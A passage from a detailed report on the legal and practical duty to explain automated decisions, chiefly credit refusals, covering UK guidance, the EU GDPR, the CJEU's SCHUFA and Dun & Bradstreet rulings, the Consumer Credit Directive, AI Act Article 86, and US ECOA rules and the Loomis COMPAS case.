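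| Fairness | What the bank did to find and reduce bias | Whether similar applicants got the same result |
| Safety and performance | How the bank tests and monitors the model | Whether the system ran properly on her application, and how uncertain its results are |
| Impact | How the bank considered the effects on people and society | What the refusal means for her, and what might have changed it |

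The bank would not have to give every applicant all six. The guidance advises organisations to choose according to the decision, the setting and the audience, and to take particular care with children and vulnerable people.

A bank with a black-box model could fill in this table except for the outcome side of the rationale explanation. For that part, the ICO tells organisations that they need to know how their algorithm works. It wants them to identify which inputs and parameters mattered most and translate the result into everyday language. The guidance therefore gives some support to both sides of the dispute over mechanism.

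One of its suggestions for fairness is that the bank could run the application again with a different ethnicity or gender and see whether the decision changes. This is easy to do from the outside but can mislead. Loi and colleagues explain that an unchanged result proves little, because a model can discriminate through a postcode that stands in for race, even if nobody gives it the applicant's race.

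The guidance is advice and has never been a statutory code. The ICO placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed British data protection law, so its advice on the six types may soon change. The ICO then consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions (ICO, 2026). Under the draft, organisations should avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also planned, but in March 2026 the government was still preparing the legislation for it (ICO, *AI and biometrics strategy update March 2026*). The code and the new guidance were both still forthcoming on 13 November, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

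### Model explanations for drivers and couriers

Lists of explanation types don't show what a finished explanation should look like, but Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) gives examples for companies that manage drivers and couriers through an app. The London charity wants these companies to keep a public register of their algorithms, explain each decision to the worker concerned, and let outsiders test the systems.

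One invented register entry covers a selfie check, which confirms that the person using an account is its owner. The company states why it chose the check (it has many workers, who come and go quickly) and why it bought the software from a supplier. It rates the photograph as high in importance and "normally decisive", and the time and type of phone as low. Five trained staff hear appeals. Another entry covers software that automatically flags workers with poor ratings for possible dismissal. Only a person can dismiss them, and reviewers overruled 10% of the decisions in 2022.

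Privacy International also considers algorithms whose inputs can't be described in plain terms. It says the company should then admit this, explain how it built the tool and how it checks the results for bias, and perhaps publish pairs of similar cases that had different outcomes. This is a practical answer to the black box problem, though a worker may find it hard to tell which published pair resembles her own case.

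A driver who fails the selfie check should learn how closely his photograph matched the stored one, how close a match the company requires and how closely his earlier photographs matched. He should also be able to ask for a human review at once or prove his identity another way. A courier who loses her account should learn how many customers complained, when and broadly why, who reviewed the case and how long they spent on it. Reasons have to be specific. A company should state how many deliveries it expected on a particular date and how many the worker made, not just that the deliveries were too slow.

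The document also gives an example of poor practice, in which a fraud detection system rates a driver "high risk" after seven failed trips. The company texts him that he is over the local fraud threshold and tells him what percentage of workers are in the same category. The message looks informative, but he can't tell from it which trips counted, why they looked like fraud or how to respond.

### Reasons instead of mechanisms

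Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that consumers need a justification more than a technical explanation. The argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) and how they defend it (the context of justification). A judge may reach a view through intuition or even prejudice, but has to defend it with facts, law and argument. Górski thinks that explanation software often gives people the equivalent of a record of which neurons fired in the judge's brain, which nobody asks a judge to provide.

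To justify a credit decision, a bank would set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argue from them to the decision. It would state what kinds of data it used, why they are relevant and how it used the score. The model could stay a black box. Górski compares the bank to a court that hears an expert witness. The court may nearly always follow the expert, but it can't just write in its judgment that the expert decided.

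A company can meet a duty to explain by giving consumers numbers taken from its model and still leave them no better off, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". A bank might tell an applicant that income makes up half the weight in its model across all applicants, although her credit history decided her own case. Even with the source code, she would not know what to do next. However, the evidence that people struggle with technical explanations supports this argument only indirectly. In the studies Górski cites, lawyers did not know what to make of texts in which the passages that mattered most to a model were highlighted. A loan applicant who reads that her missed payment lowered her score by ten points has an easier task.

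Separating reasons from causes also carries a risk, because a bank could defend a refusal with a good reason that had nothing to do with it. If a mistyped debt pushed the applicant's score below the pass mark but the bank's letter cites her missed payment, she will contest the wrong fact. When a court's reasons fail, a higher court can overturn the judgment. A bank's justification would deserve similar trust if the bank had to reconsider the loan whenever its stated reasons were wrong. Even then, the bank would need to know which facts had affected the score.

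### Two letters to the applicant

The invented bank could write to its refused applicant like this:

> Thank you for your application. We use advanced technology to make fair and responsible lending decisions. After considering a wide range of factors, we are unable to offer you a loan on this occasion. We review our systems regularly to make sure that they meet the highest standards.

Or it could write this:

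> A computer model gave your application 54 points. We lend to people with 60 or more, because too many borrowers below that mark fall behind. The score estimates whether you would go two years without falling more than 90 days behind. Income raises it, and debts and missed payments lower it. You told us that you earn €30,000 and owe €8,000, and the credit register lists one missed payment. We used nothing else. The model makes mistakes. In our last test, it would have refused 11% of the women and 9% of the men who repaid. The register is sometimes wrong, and the model has no information on why anyone missed a payment. We are responsible for this decision, even though another company supplied the model. If you think it is wrong, you can write to our lending review team within three months. A loan officer who can overrule the score will reply within two weeks.

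People outside the bank can check nearly every statement in the second letter. The applicant can consult the register, and a regulator can ask for the test results. The first letter commits the bank to almost nothing, and the bank could send it to anyone it refused, for any reason, whether or not it used a model. Adding a paragraph about the bank's ethics committee would not fix this.

The second letter does not contain the formula, and a bank with a black-box model could write nearly all of it. But the bank could write the sentence about what raises and lowers the score only after testing how the model responds to changes in income or debt.

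### Is this only public relations?

A sceptic could call all these documents advertising, because organisations write them about themselves, choose which tests to report and benefit from looking responsible. The ICO's guidance partly supports this view, since it lists trust or reassurance among the purposes of four of its six types of explanation. A bank that wants to reassure people will choose different facts from one that wants to help them object.

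A document is harder to turn into advertising if someone else decides what it must contain. Privacy International's register has a line for consultation with workers, and in the selfie-check example the entry is "None", which a company would be unlikely to volunteer. A union could also ask whether the 10% of decisions that reviewers overruled means that the software is often wrong, or that reviewers approve almost everything it flags. Loi and colleagues likewise want providers to commit publicly to a goal and a measure so that others can criticise both, but they do not expect providers to have a perfect justification.

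But specific statements can still be false, and a specific falsehood is more convincing than a vague one. This is why Privacy International also wants unions, researchers and workers to have access to a working copy of the system. Drivers could, for example, simulate customers' requests and see who gets the jobs. Without such access or an independent audit, readers have to trust what the company says.

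The applicant can't learn whether the bank was right about her, even from a complete and honest account of the system. In the bank's test, the model would have refused one in ten of the people who repaid. She may be a similar case, but she can't tell from the error rate. The ICO accepts that organisations may not be able to guarantee accuracy in an individual case, and asks them to show that the system was working properly when it made the decision.

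The second letter also leaves out what would have changed the result. Without the missed payment she would have scored 64 and got the loan, and if she had owed 4,000 euros less she would have scored 62. A bank with a black box could find this out by changing her details and rerunning the application, and could then give her a counterfactual explanation. The bank could not put this explanation in a public register, because it depends on her file.

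## What must people be told under European law?

When a bank in the European Union uses a model to refuse an applicant a loan, the law governs how much the bank must tell her. The main source of her rights is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles information about people. The EU has since added a right to an explanation for people who apply for consumer credit, and another for people affected by certain AI systems.

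### What the GDPR provides

Under the GDPR, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data, and the "data subject" is the person the data is about. The bank is a controller, and so is a company that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks.

Three articles of the GDPR require controllers to tell people about automated decisions. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds about her. All three use the same key wording, which requires the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. Article 12 requires the controller to give this information concisely and in plain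 language.

Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her data and to know what the bank uses it for and, if the bank got it from someone else, whatever the bank knows about its source. The refused applicant can therefore learn that her file contains a missed payment, and that the entry came from the credit register, before anyone has to explain the model. The bank normally has a month to reply and can't charge her.

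The duty to explain the logic is tied to Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

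None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among its safeguards. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and give the reasons for them. They help courts interpret a law, but they do not create binding rights on their own.

### A right to an explanation, or only to information?

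Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman began the dispute in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought the explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that someone could tell, for example, whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely.

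Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. In their view, the binding articles guarantee only a "right to be informed" about the system in general, so a bank could give everyone the same explanation.

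They had two main arguments. The first was that the European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation into the article on automated decisions, but the final text has it only in the recital, which suggests that the legislators left it out of the article on purpose. The second was about timing. Articles 13 and 14 require the bank to inform the applicant when it obtains her data, and there is usually no decision to explain at that point. They argued that Article 15 should have the same meaning because it has the same wording.

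In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to an explanation, whatever people call it. They read "meaningful" as requiring information that the person concerned, who usually has no technical training, can understand and use to exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one could explain a system without explaining its decisions, because someone who fully understands how a system treats its inputs can work out why it produced a given output.

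That last point is true of the invented bank's one-line formula. It is less helpful with a gradient-boosting model, because nobody outside the bank could tell from a general description whether the missed payment or the debt had made the difference. But Selbst and Powles were more convincing about timing. People can make a request under Article 15 after they have been refused, when there is a decision to explain, and the same words can reasonably require more at that stage.

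### What national courts ordered

While scholars argued, people went to court, and *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2024), by Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos, reviews the resulting judgments. According to Górski, who draws on their review, claimants in several countries asked companies for source code, algorithms or the formulas behind credit scores. The courts weighed these requests against the companies' commercial interests and concluded that people need not be able to recalculate their own scores. In practice, companies had to disclose the kinds of data they used, the main factors, the model's purpose and the part that automation played in the decision, but they could keep the source code and exact parameters secret.

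Most courts did not press companies to explain how a system had reached a particular result. In a case that drivers brought against Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required Uber to disclose only the weights that factors had across all cases, and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. But in an opinion on a German credit-scoring case, an adviser to the EU's highest court proposed that people should learn both the general weight of each factor and the reasons for their own result.

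### Who made the decision?

The German case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a credit agency whose scores German banks use widely. SCHUFA had told OQ, a loan applicant, their score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which facts it weighed and how heavily, claiming these were trade secrets. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on what EU law means, decided the case in December 2023.

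It was hard to say who had made an automated decision. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on the case, explains that SCHUFA calculated the score by algorithm but did not decide on the loan. The bank relied heavily on the score, but one of its employees made the final decision. If neither company had made a solely automated decision, neither owed OQ any information about the logic behind the score. SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated, but the bank probably couldn't have explained it.

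The CJEU closed this gap by treating the production of the score as itself an automated decision. This holds whenever a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it, according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* by the law firm Bristows. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position can therefore score people only if one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left it to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

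How strongly a bank draws on a score depends on what its staff do with it. At the invented bank, the clerk follows the pass mark, so the applicant has a right to an explanation even if the clerk signs the letter. That would change if loan officers read every file and often departed from the score. Even before the judgment, lawyers accepted that a human reviewer counts only if he has the training and authority to reach a different result, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian ministry of social affairs.

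### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind its prediction about her. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had already given her a score and explained that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from this how the company had arrived at its prediction. The judgment became final, but the company sent her nothing more, and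 the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough.

CK then asked the Vienna Administrative Court to enforce it. The court had to work out exactly what the company should hand over, so it appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
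- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data would have received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

CK had good reason to check what Dun & Bradstreet had told her. It said she had very good credit, yet its assessment had led the phone operator to refuse her a contract at €10 a month. The Vienna court pointed out that if people can't check an explanation, a controller can give them a false one, which makes the right to an explanation worthless. It asked the CJEU how much the GDPR entitles people to know.

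### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. The ruling settled whether such a right exists, a question that had divided Wachter and her colleagues from their critics.

The judges first compared the wording in different languages. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version and to "relevant" in the Romanian one, and the judges decided that the information should be all three. They took the phrase "procedure and principles" from the Czech and Polish words for "logic". But they relied mostly on the purpose of the right. People may contest an automated decision under Article 22, and they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. They therefore need an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied"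 to their data to reach the result.

Because of the word "actually", the bank can't satisfy Article 15 by giving a respectable reason that played no part in the refusal. Its explanation has to be what computer scientists call "faithful".

The explanation also has to be readable. The CJEU held that a controller cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For a model made of several hundred decision trees, a complete list of steps would be accurate, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. The judgment does not prohibit formulas, so the invented bank could include its single line of arithmetic if it also explained in words what the line means.

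A controller also cannot excuse itself by pointing to the complexity of its system. It must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data the controller used. The CJEU relied here on guidelines by European data protection authorities, which advise controllers to find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria for a decision. A bank that cannot find out how its model processed an applicant's data would have trouble complying, even if it honestly described how the system works in general.

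The CJEU requires an explanation of which facts counted and how the system used them. This is closer to an account of the system's logic than to a disclosure of its inner workings, although the judgment's phrase "functioning of the mechanism" sounds like a demand for such disclosure. Some national courts had asked for less. A table of average weights would hardly be enough now, because it does not show which data the company used about a particular person or how it got from those data to her result.

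The judges also suggested that, for profiling of the kind CK faced, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, like telling the bank's applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such explanations in 2017, with the computer scientist Chris Russell, as a way to inform people without explaining a system's internal workings.

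The suggestion is useful to companies, but they would be unwise to treat it as a guarantee. The CJEU wrote only that the national court "could" accept such information, and it separately requires that people understand which of their data the controller used. An applicant who reads only about the missed payment, for example, will not learn that the bank also counted her debts, perhaps wrongly. The bank would be safer if it also told her which data it used.

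The CJEU gave people less help with verification. It noted that another part of Article 15 already lets people see their data and check that it is correct. If Dun & Bradstreet had never sent CK the assessment it made for the phone operator, she could demand that too, and the company would have to explain why the two results differed. But the judgment does not automatically entitle her to the formula or other people's scores, so she may still have to take the company's word for how it calculated hers.

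In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, the CJEU treated opacity as a reason to exclude a technology. EU law requires authorities to compare passengers with criteria fixed in advance, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human review. It added that with such systems it might be impossible to understand why a passenger had been flagged, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. For credit scores, by contrast, the CJEU has asked companies to explain complex systems without telling them to use simpler ones.

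### Trade secrets and enforcement

A company can no longer decide alone to keep part of its explanation secret. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it must give the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a law, because courts have to weigh the interests case by case and a country cannot fix the outcome in advance.

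The applicant receives an explanation she can read, and an authority or court with the power to demand the formula can check whether the explanation is true. This is sensible for people who could do nothing with a formula, but it depends on the authority or court taking up the case and on the applicant persisting. CK waited more than five years after her first court victory for the CJEU's answer in a dispute over a phone contract worth €120 a year.

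Authorities can also impose fines. In January 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €10 million for not telling drivers how long it kept their data and for making it needlessly complicated for them to request a copy.

Drivers and couriers now have a more specific right under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports. If the platform suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it has to give its reasons in writing. The worker can then ask for a human review. A platform can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve the software's recommendation, because they also cover decisions that the system only supports.

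### Credit applicants and the AI Act

Two other rights overlap with the GDPR. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has applied through the laws of each EU country since 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, the list includes systems for assessing students, selecting job applicants, granting public benefits, scoring credit and pricing life and health insurance, as well as various uses in policing and migration.

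| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone subject to an automated decision | A consumer who applies for credit | Anyone affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output |
| Who must answer | The controller, which may be the company that made the score | The lender | The deployer |
| Degree of automation | Solely automated, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | The assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A person may decide, on the basis of the output |
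| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | No separate condition | Legal or similarly significant, and in her view harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What to explain | The logic, the significance and the envisaged consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
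| Reconsideration | Human intervention and a right to contest | A right to give her view and request a review | None in the article itself |

For a loan applicant, the most practical difference between the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive is how much automation triggers the duty to explain. Under the GDPR, a bank can argue that it has no such duty because its loan officers make up their own minds. Górski points out that under the Directive, automated processing only has to be involved in the assessment. A bank therefore still owes an explanation when its officers consider every application carefully but see an automated score as they do so.

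The directive takes the word "logic" from the GDPR, and Górski expects courts to use the GDPR as a guide to its meaning. Unlike the GDPR, the directive requires the lender to explain the effects of the processing "on the decision". This phrase refers to a decision the lender has already made, whereas Wachter and her colleagues argued that "envisaged consequences" in the GDPR refers to the future. A lender probably could not comply without explaining the individual case.

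The word "risks" is also new, and the directive does not define it. It most naturally means that the lender should explain what can go wrong when it processes data automatically, such as an outdated entry in the credit register or a model that wrongly turns away some reliable borrowers. Of the three rights in the table, only this one explicitly requires both the logic and the risks. Article 15 of the GDPR separately lets applicants ask for the purpose of the processing, and the directive lets them ask for a review. A consumer who uses both laws can therefore ask for nearly everything that people need, according to the view that the model may stay a black box.

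Article 86 covers the decision as a whole, including the part that people played in it, and does not use the words "logic" or "risks". Suppose software ranks 200 job applicants and a manager interviews the top 20. A rejected applicant should learn that the software ranked her and that the manager never looked further down the list. It is less clear whether she can also learn why she ranked 57th. Learning only that a ranking took place would tell her very little, though, and the recital to Article 86 states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The ranking was also surely a main element of the decision if it ended her application.

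The European Parliament added the right to an explanation in Article 86 in June 2023, after two years of discussion of the AI Act. It was not in the Commission's draft or the position of the member states' governments. Wendehorst and Dorffner trace it at least indirectly to proposals in an earlier study that Wendehorst wrote for the ministry. The aim was to cover decisions in which a person takes part but relies on the machine, which many lawyers thought the GDPR did not cover. Wendehorst and Dorffner acknowledge that the SCHUFA judgment has since removed much of the need for the new right. But they argue that legislators cannot have meant it to add nothing, so Article 86 should cover every use that can substantially influence the result. The recital is narrower, since it refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

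The AI Act exempts systems on the list from the high-risk category if they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they perform only a narrow preparatory task. Most commentators think that this exemption also limits Article 86. If so, Wendehorst and Dorffner note, a deployer could refuse to explain a decision by claiming that it had used the system only for such a task, and the applicant would have no way of knowing whether this was true. They would therefore accept the exemption only if it already applies to the system as the provider supplies it, so that a deployer of a high-risk system could not avoid giving an explanation by describing its own use as minor.

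Article 86 will seldom matter for consumer loans. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. But a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van for her business is not acting as a consumer. She is still a natural person whose creditworthiness the bank assesses, so Article 86 could help her if a loan officer made the decision and the GDPR's right did not apply.

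### Does Article 86 apply yet?

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed a large part of the AI Act. The main rules on Annex III systems will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, mostly because the technical standards were not ready. Two articles near the end of the Act determine whether people have to wait that long for an explanation.

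EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. None of the exceptions mentions Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. On the wording of Article 113, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the same date.

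A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply until then. This argument is not very convincing, because Article 86 refers to the systems listed in Annex III, and anyone can already read that list.

A more serious obstacle is Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems that reached the market before the rules of Chapter III start to apply. For Annex III, that presumably means before 2 December 2027. The AI Act applies to the "operators" of such systems, a term that includes deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Every system in use today reached the market before December 2027. Read literally, the article means that no deployer has to answer a request under Article 86 yet, and that some never will if they leave their systems unchanged.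 Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

A court could reject the literal reading and conclude that the grace period was never meant to suspend an individual's right. In the recital on this period, the European Union says it wants to give providers enough time, and refers to certification and to further units of a system already on sale. These concerns about products have little to do with whether an employer can explain why it rejected someone. But the court would have to read "this Regulation" as meaning only part of the regulation, which is a strained interpretation. The better view is that Article 86 is formally in force but that people may be unable to rely on it against most deployers for now. Someone who wants an explanation today would do better to use the GDPR or, for a consumer loan, the Consumer Credit Directive.

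### Learning that a system was involved

People will not ask for an explanation if they don't know that AI was used in the decision. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The law firm Cooley confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. It covers a chatbot on the bank's website but not the model that scores the application, because the applicant never interacts with that model.

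Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about those people. Wendehorst and Dorffner regard it as closely connected with Article 86. But it is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it will not apply until December 2027. Even if a rejected job applicant already has a right to an explanation under the AI Act, the Act does not yet require the employer to tell her that it used such a system.

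Other laws fill part of the gap. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to disclose solely automated decisions without being asked. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders that reject an application to tell the consumer if they based the assessment on automated processing. The gap is widest for job applicants and others when a person makes the decision with help from a model.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

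In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. These conditions are much the same as the present exceptions to the right. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. A bank could then defend automated loan refusals more easily, because nobody could object that loan officers used to do the same job.

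The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain. The CJEU derived the right to an explanation largely from these, so its reasoning should still apply. Another part of the proposal may affect explanations more, because it would let controllers reject access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If an applicant asks a bank for the logic behind a refusal because she is thinking of suing, the bank might call her request an abuse.

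The proposal has moved slowly. A vote planned for 29 June 2026 was delayed by disagreement over the content, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU had separated the changes to the AI Act from the rest of the package so that they could pass before August, while the Parliament and the Council continued negotiations on the GDPR. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says an agreement is likely in the first half of 2027.

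## What counts as an adequate reason in American and British law?

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids them to discriminate by race, sex, age and similar characteristics, and since 1976 it has also required them to tell refused applicants why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gives two reasons for requiring explanations. Lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

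### The principal reasons

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on refusals, requires a lender to answer a complete application within 30 days. If the lender refuses, it must give the applicant its "specific" and "principal" reasons in writing, or tell her that she can have them if she asks within 60 days.

The rule covers refusals by loan officers as well as models, so an American applicant doesn't have to prove that a machine made the decision. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a bank that uses both must give reasons from the stage at which the applicant failed. If her score fell in a middle band and a loan officer then turned her down, the bank must give reasons from both stages.

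The CFPB doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders may choose among several methods for selecting the reasons. They must include every principal reason, even one that seems unrelated to repaying a loan, such as the age of the applicant's car. But they don't have to explain how or why a fact counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time.

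The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* show how little this can amount to. One is a checklist of 23 reasons, including "length of employment", "bankruptcy" and "no credit file", with a space for others. Another is a letter for lenders that use credit scoring. It explains that the system gives points to each item of information, based on how large numbers of past customers repaid, and that the applicant did not score enough. It then lists four reasons:

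- insufficient bank references
- type of occupation
- insufficient credit experience
- number of recent inquiries on her credit report.

The rejected loan applicant learns that her occupation counted against her, but not which occupations score better or whether having one of them would have got her the loan.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps her check the facts. If the bank used a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If it used the agency's credit score, it must also disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. The bank must still give its own reasons, since it may have refused her for something the agency never considered. Employers, landlords and insurers who act on such reports must also send notices under this law.

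### Why vague reasons fail

A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. Either statement would be true of almost everyone it refuses, so the applicant would learn nothing about her own case.

A reason can also be too broad. A lender that considers references from banks but not finance companies must write "insufficient bank references". An applicant who read "insufficient credit references" might get another reference from a finance company, which would not help her.

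Ticking the nearest box on the form isn't enough either. If the invented bank's applicant were in America, the box for "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" would fit her missed payment well. The nearest box for her debts would be "excessive obligations in relation to income", but the bank's formula subtracts the same points for a debt whatever the borrower earns. So the bank should arguably write "amount of debt" in the space for other reasons.

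### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

In 2022 the CFPB concluded that ECOA does not let lenders use models so complex that they cannot accurately identify their reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote adds that lenders who explain a model by approximating it must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. This is a practical answer to the philosophers' doubt about whether anyone can reliably explain such models. A lender may use a black box if it can find the true reasons for each refusal, but it bears the risk of being unable to do so.

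The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with models that draw on unusual data, such as shopping habits. If a lender uses a model that rejects an applicant because of her profession, the lender probably can't give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if it used her profession to predict her income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would likely have to give details, such as the type of shop or goods, because "purchasing history" is too vague. The CFPB argued that specific reasons matter more when the facts are surprising, since a customer is unlikely to guess that a visit to a particular shop affected her credit.

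The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It gave three reasons in its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal: it wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anyone had relied on the guidance in a way that required keeping it. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

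The duty to give reasons survived, because the circulars had only interpreted it. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, the official interpretation requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, and none of these texts makes an exception for complex models. A court could easily reach the CFPB's 2022 conclusion from them alone. But applicants have lost a regulator committed to enforcing that conclusion. Other agencies and state attorneys general can still act, and applicants can sue lenders themselves, though few people would go to court over an uninformative letter.

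In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to state that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. This is liability for rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change, gives its effective date as 21 July 2026. The CFPB's summary mentions no change to the duty to give reasons, but the amendment affects what applicants can do with them. If a lender tells a woman that her occupation counted against her, and she finds that the lender marks down jobs held mostly by women, that pattern alone would not give her a claim under ECOA. She would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, which four short reasons are unlikely to reveal.

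### Two secret scores in court

ECOA covers only credit. People who face a decision by a public body can instead rely on the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law. Two well-known cases tested whether decisions that use a secret score can meet this requirement.

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report for his sentencing included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

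Loomis could see his scores and the answers that had gone into them, but not how COMPAS weighed those answers, because the company that sold it treated this as a trade secret. He argued that this prevented him from challenging the accuracy of the scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that the program had used his own answers and public records of his crimes, and that he had been free to check both. It also accepted that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

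The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing the scores to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether such tools rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

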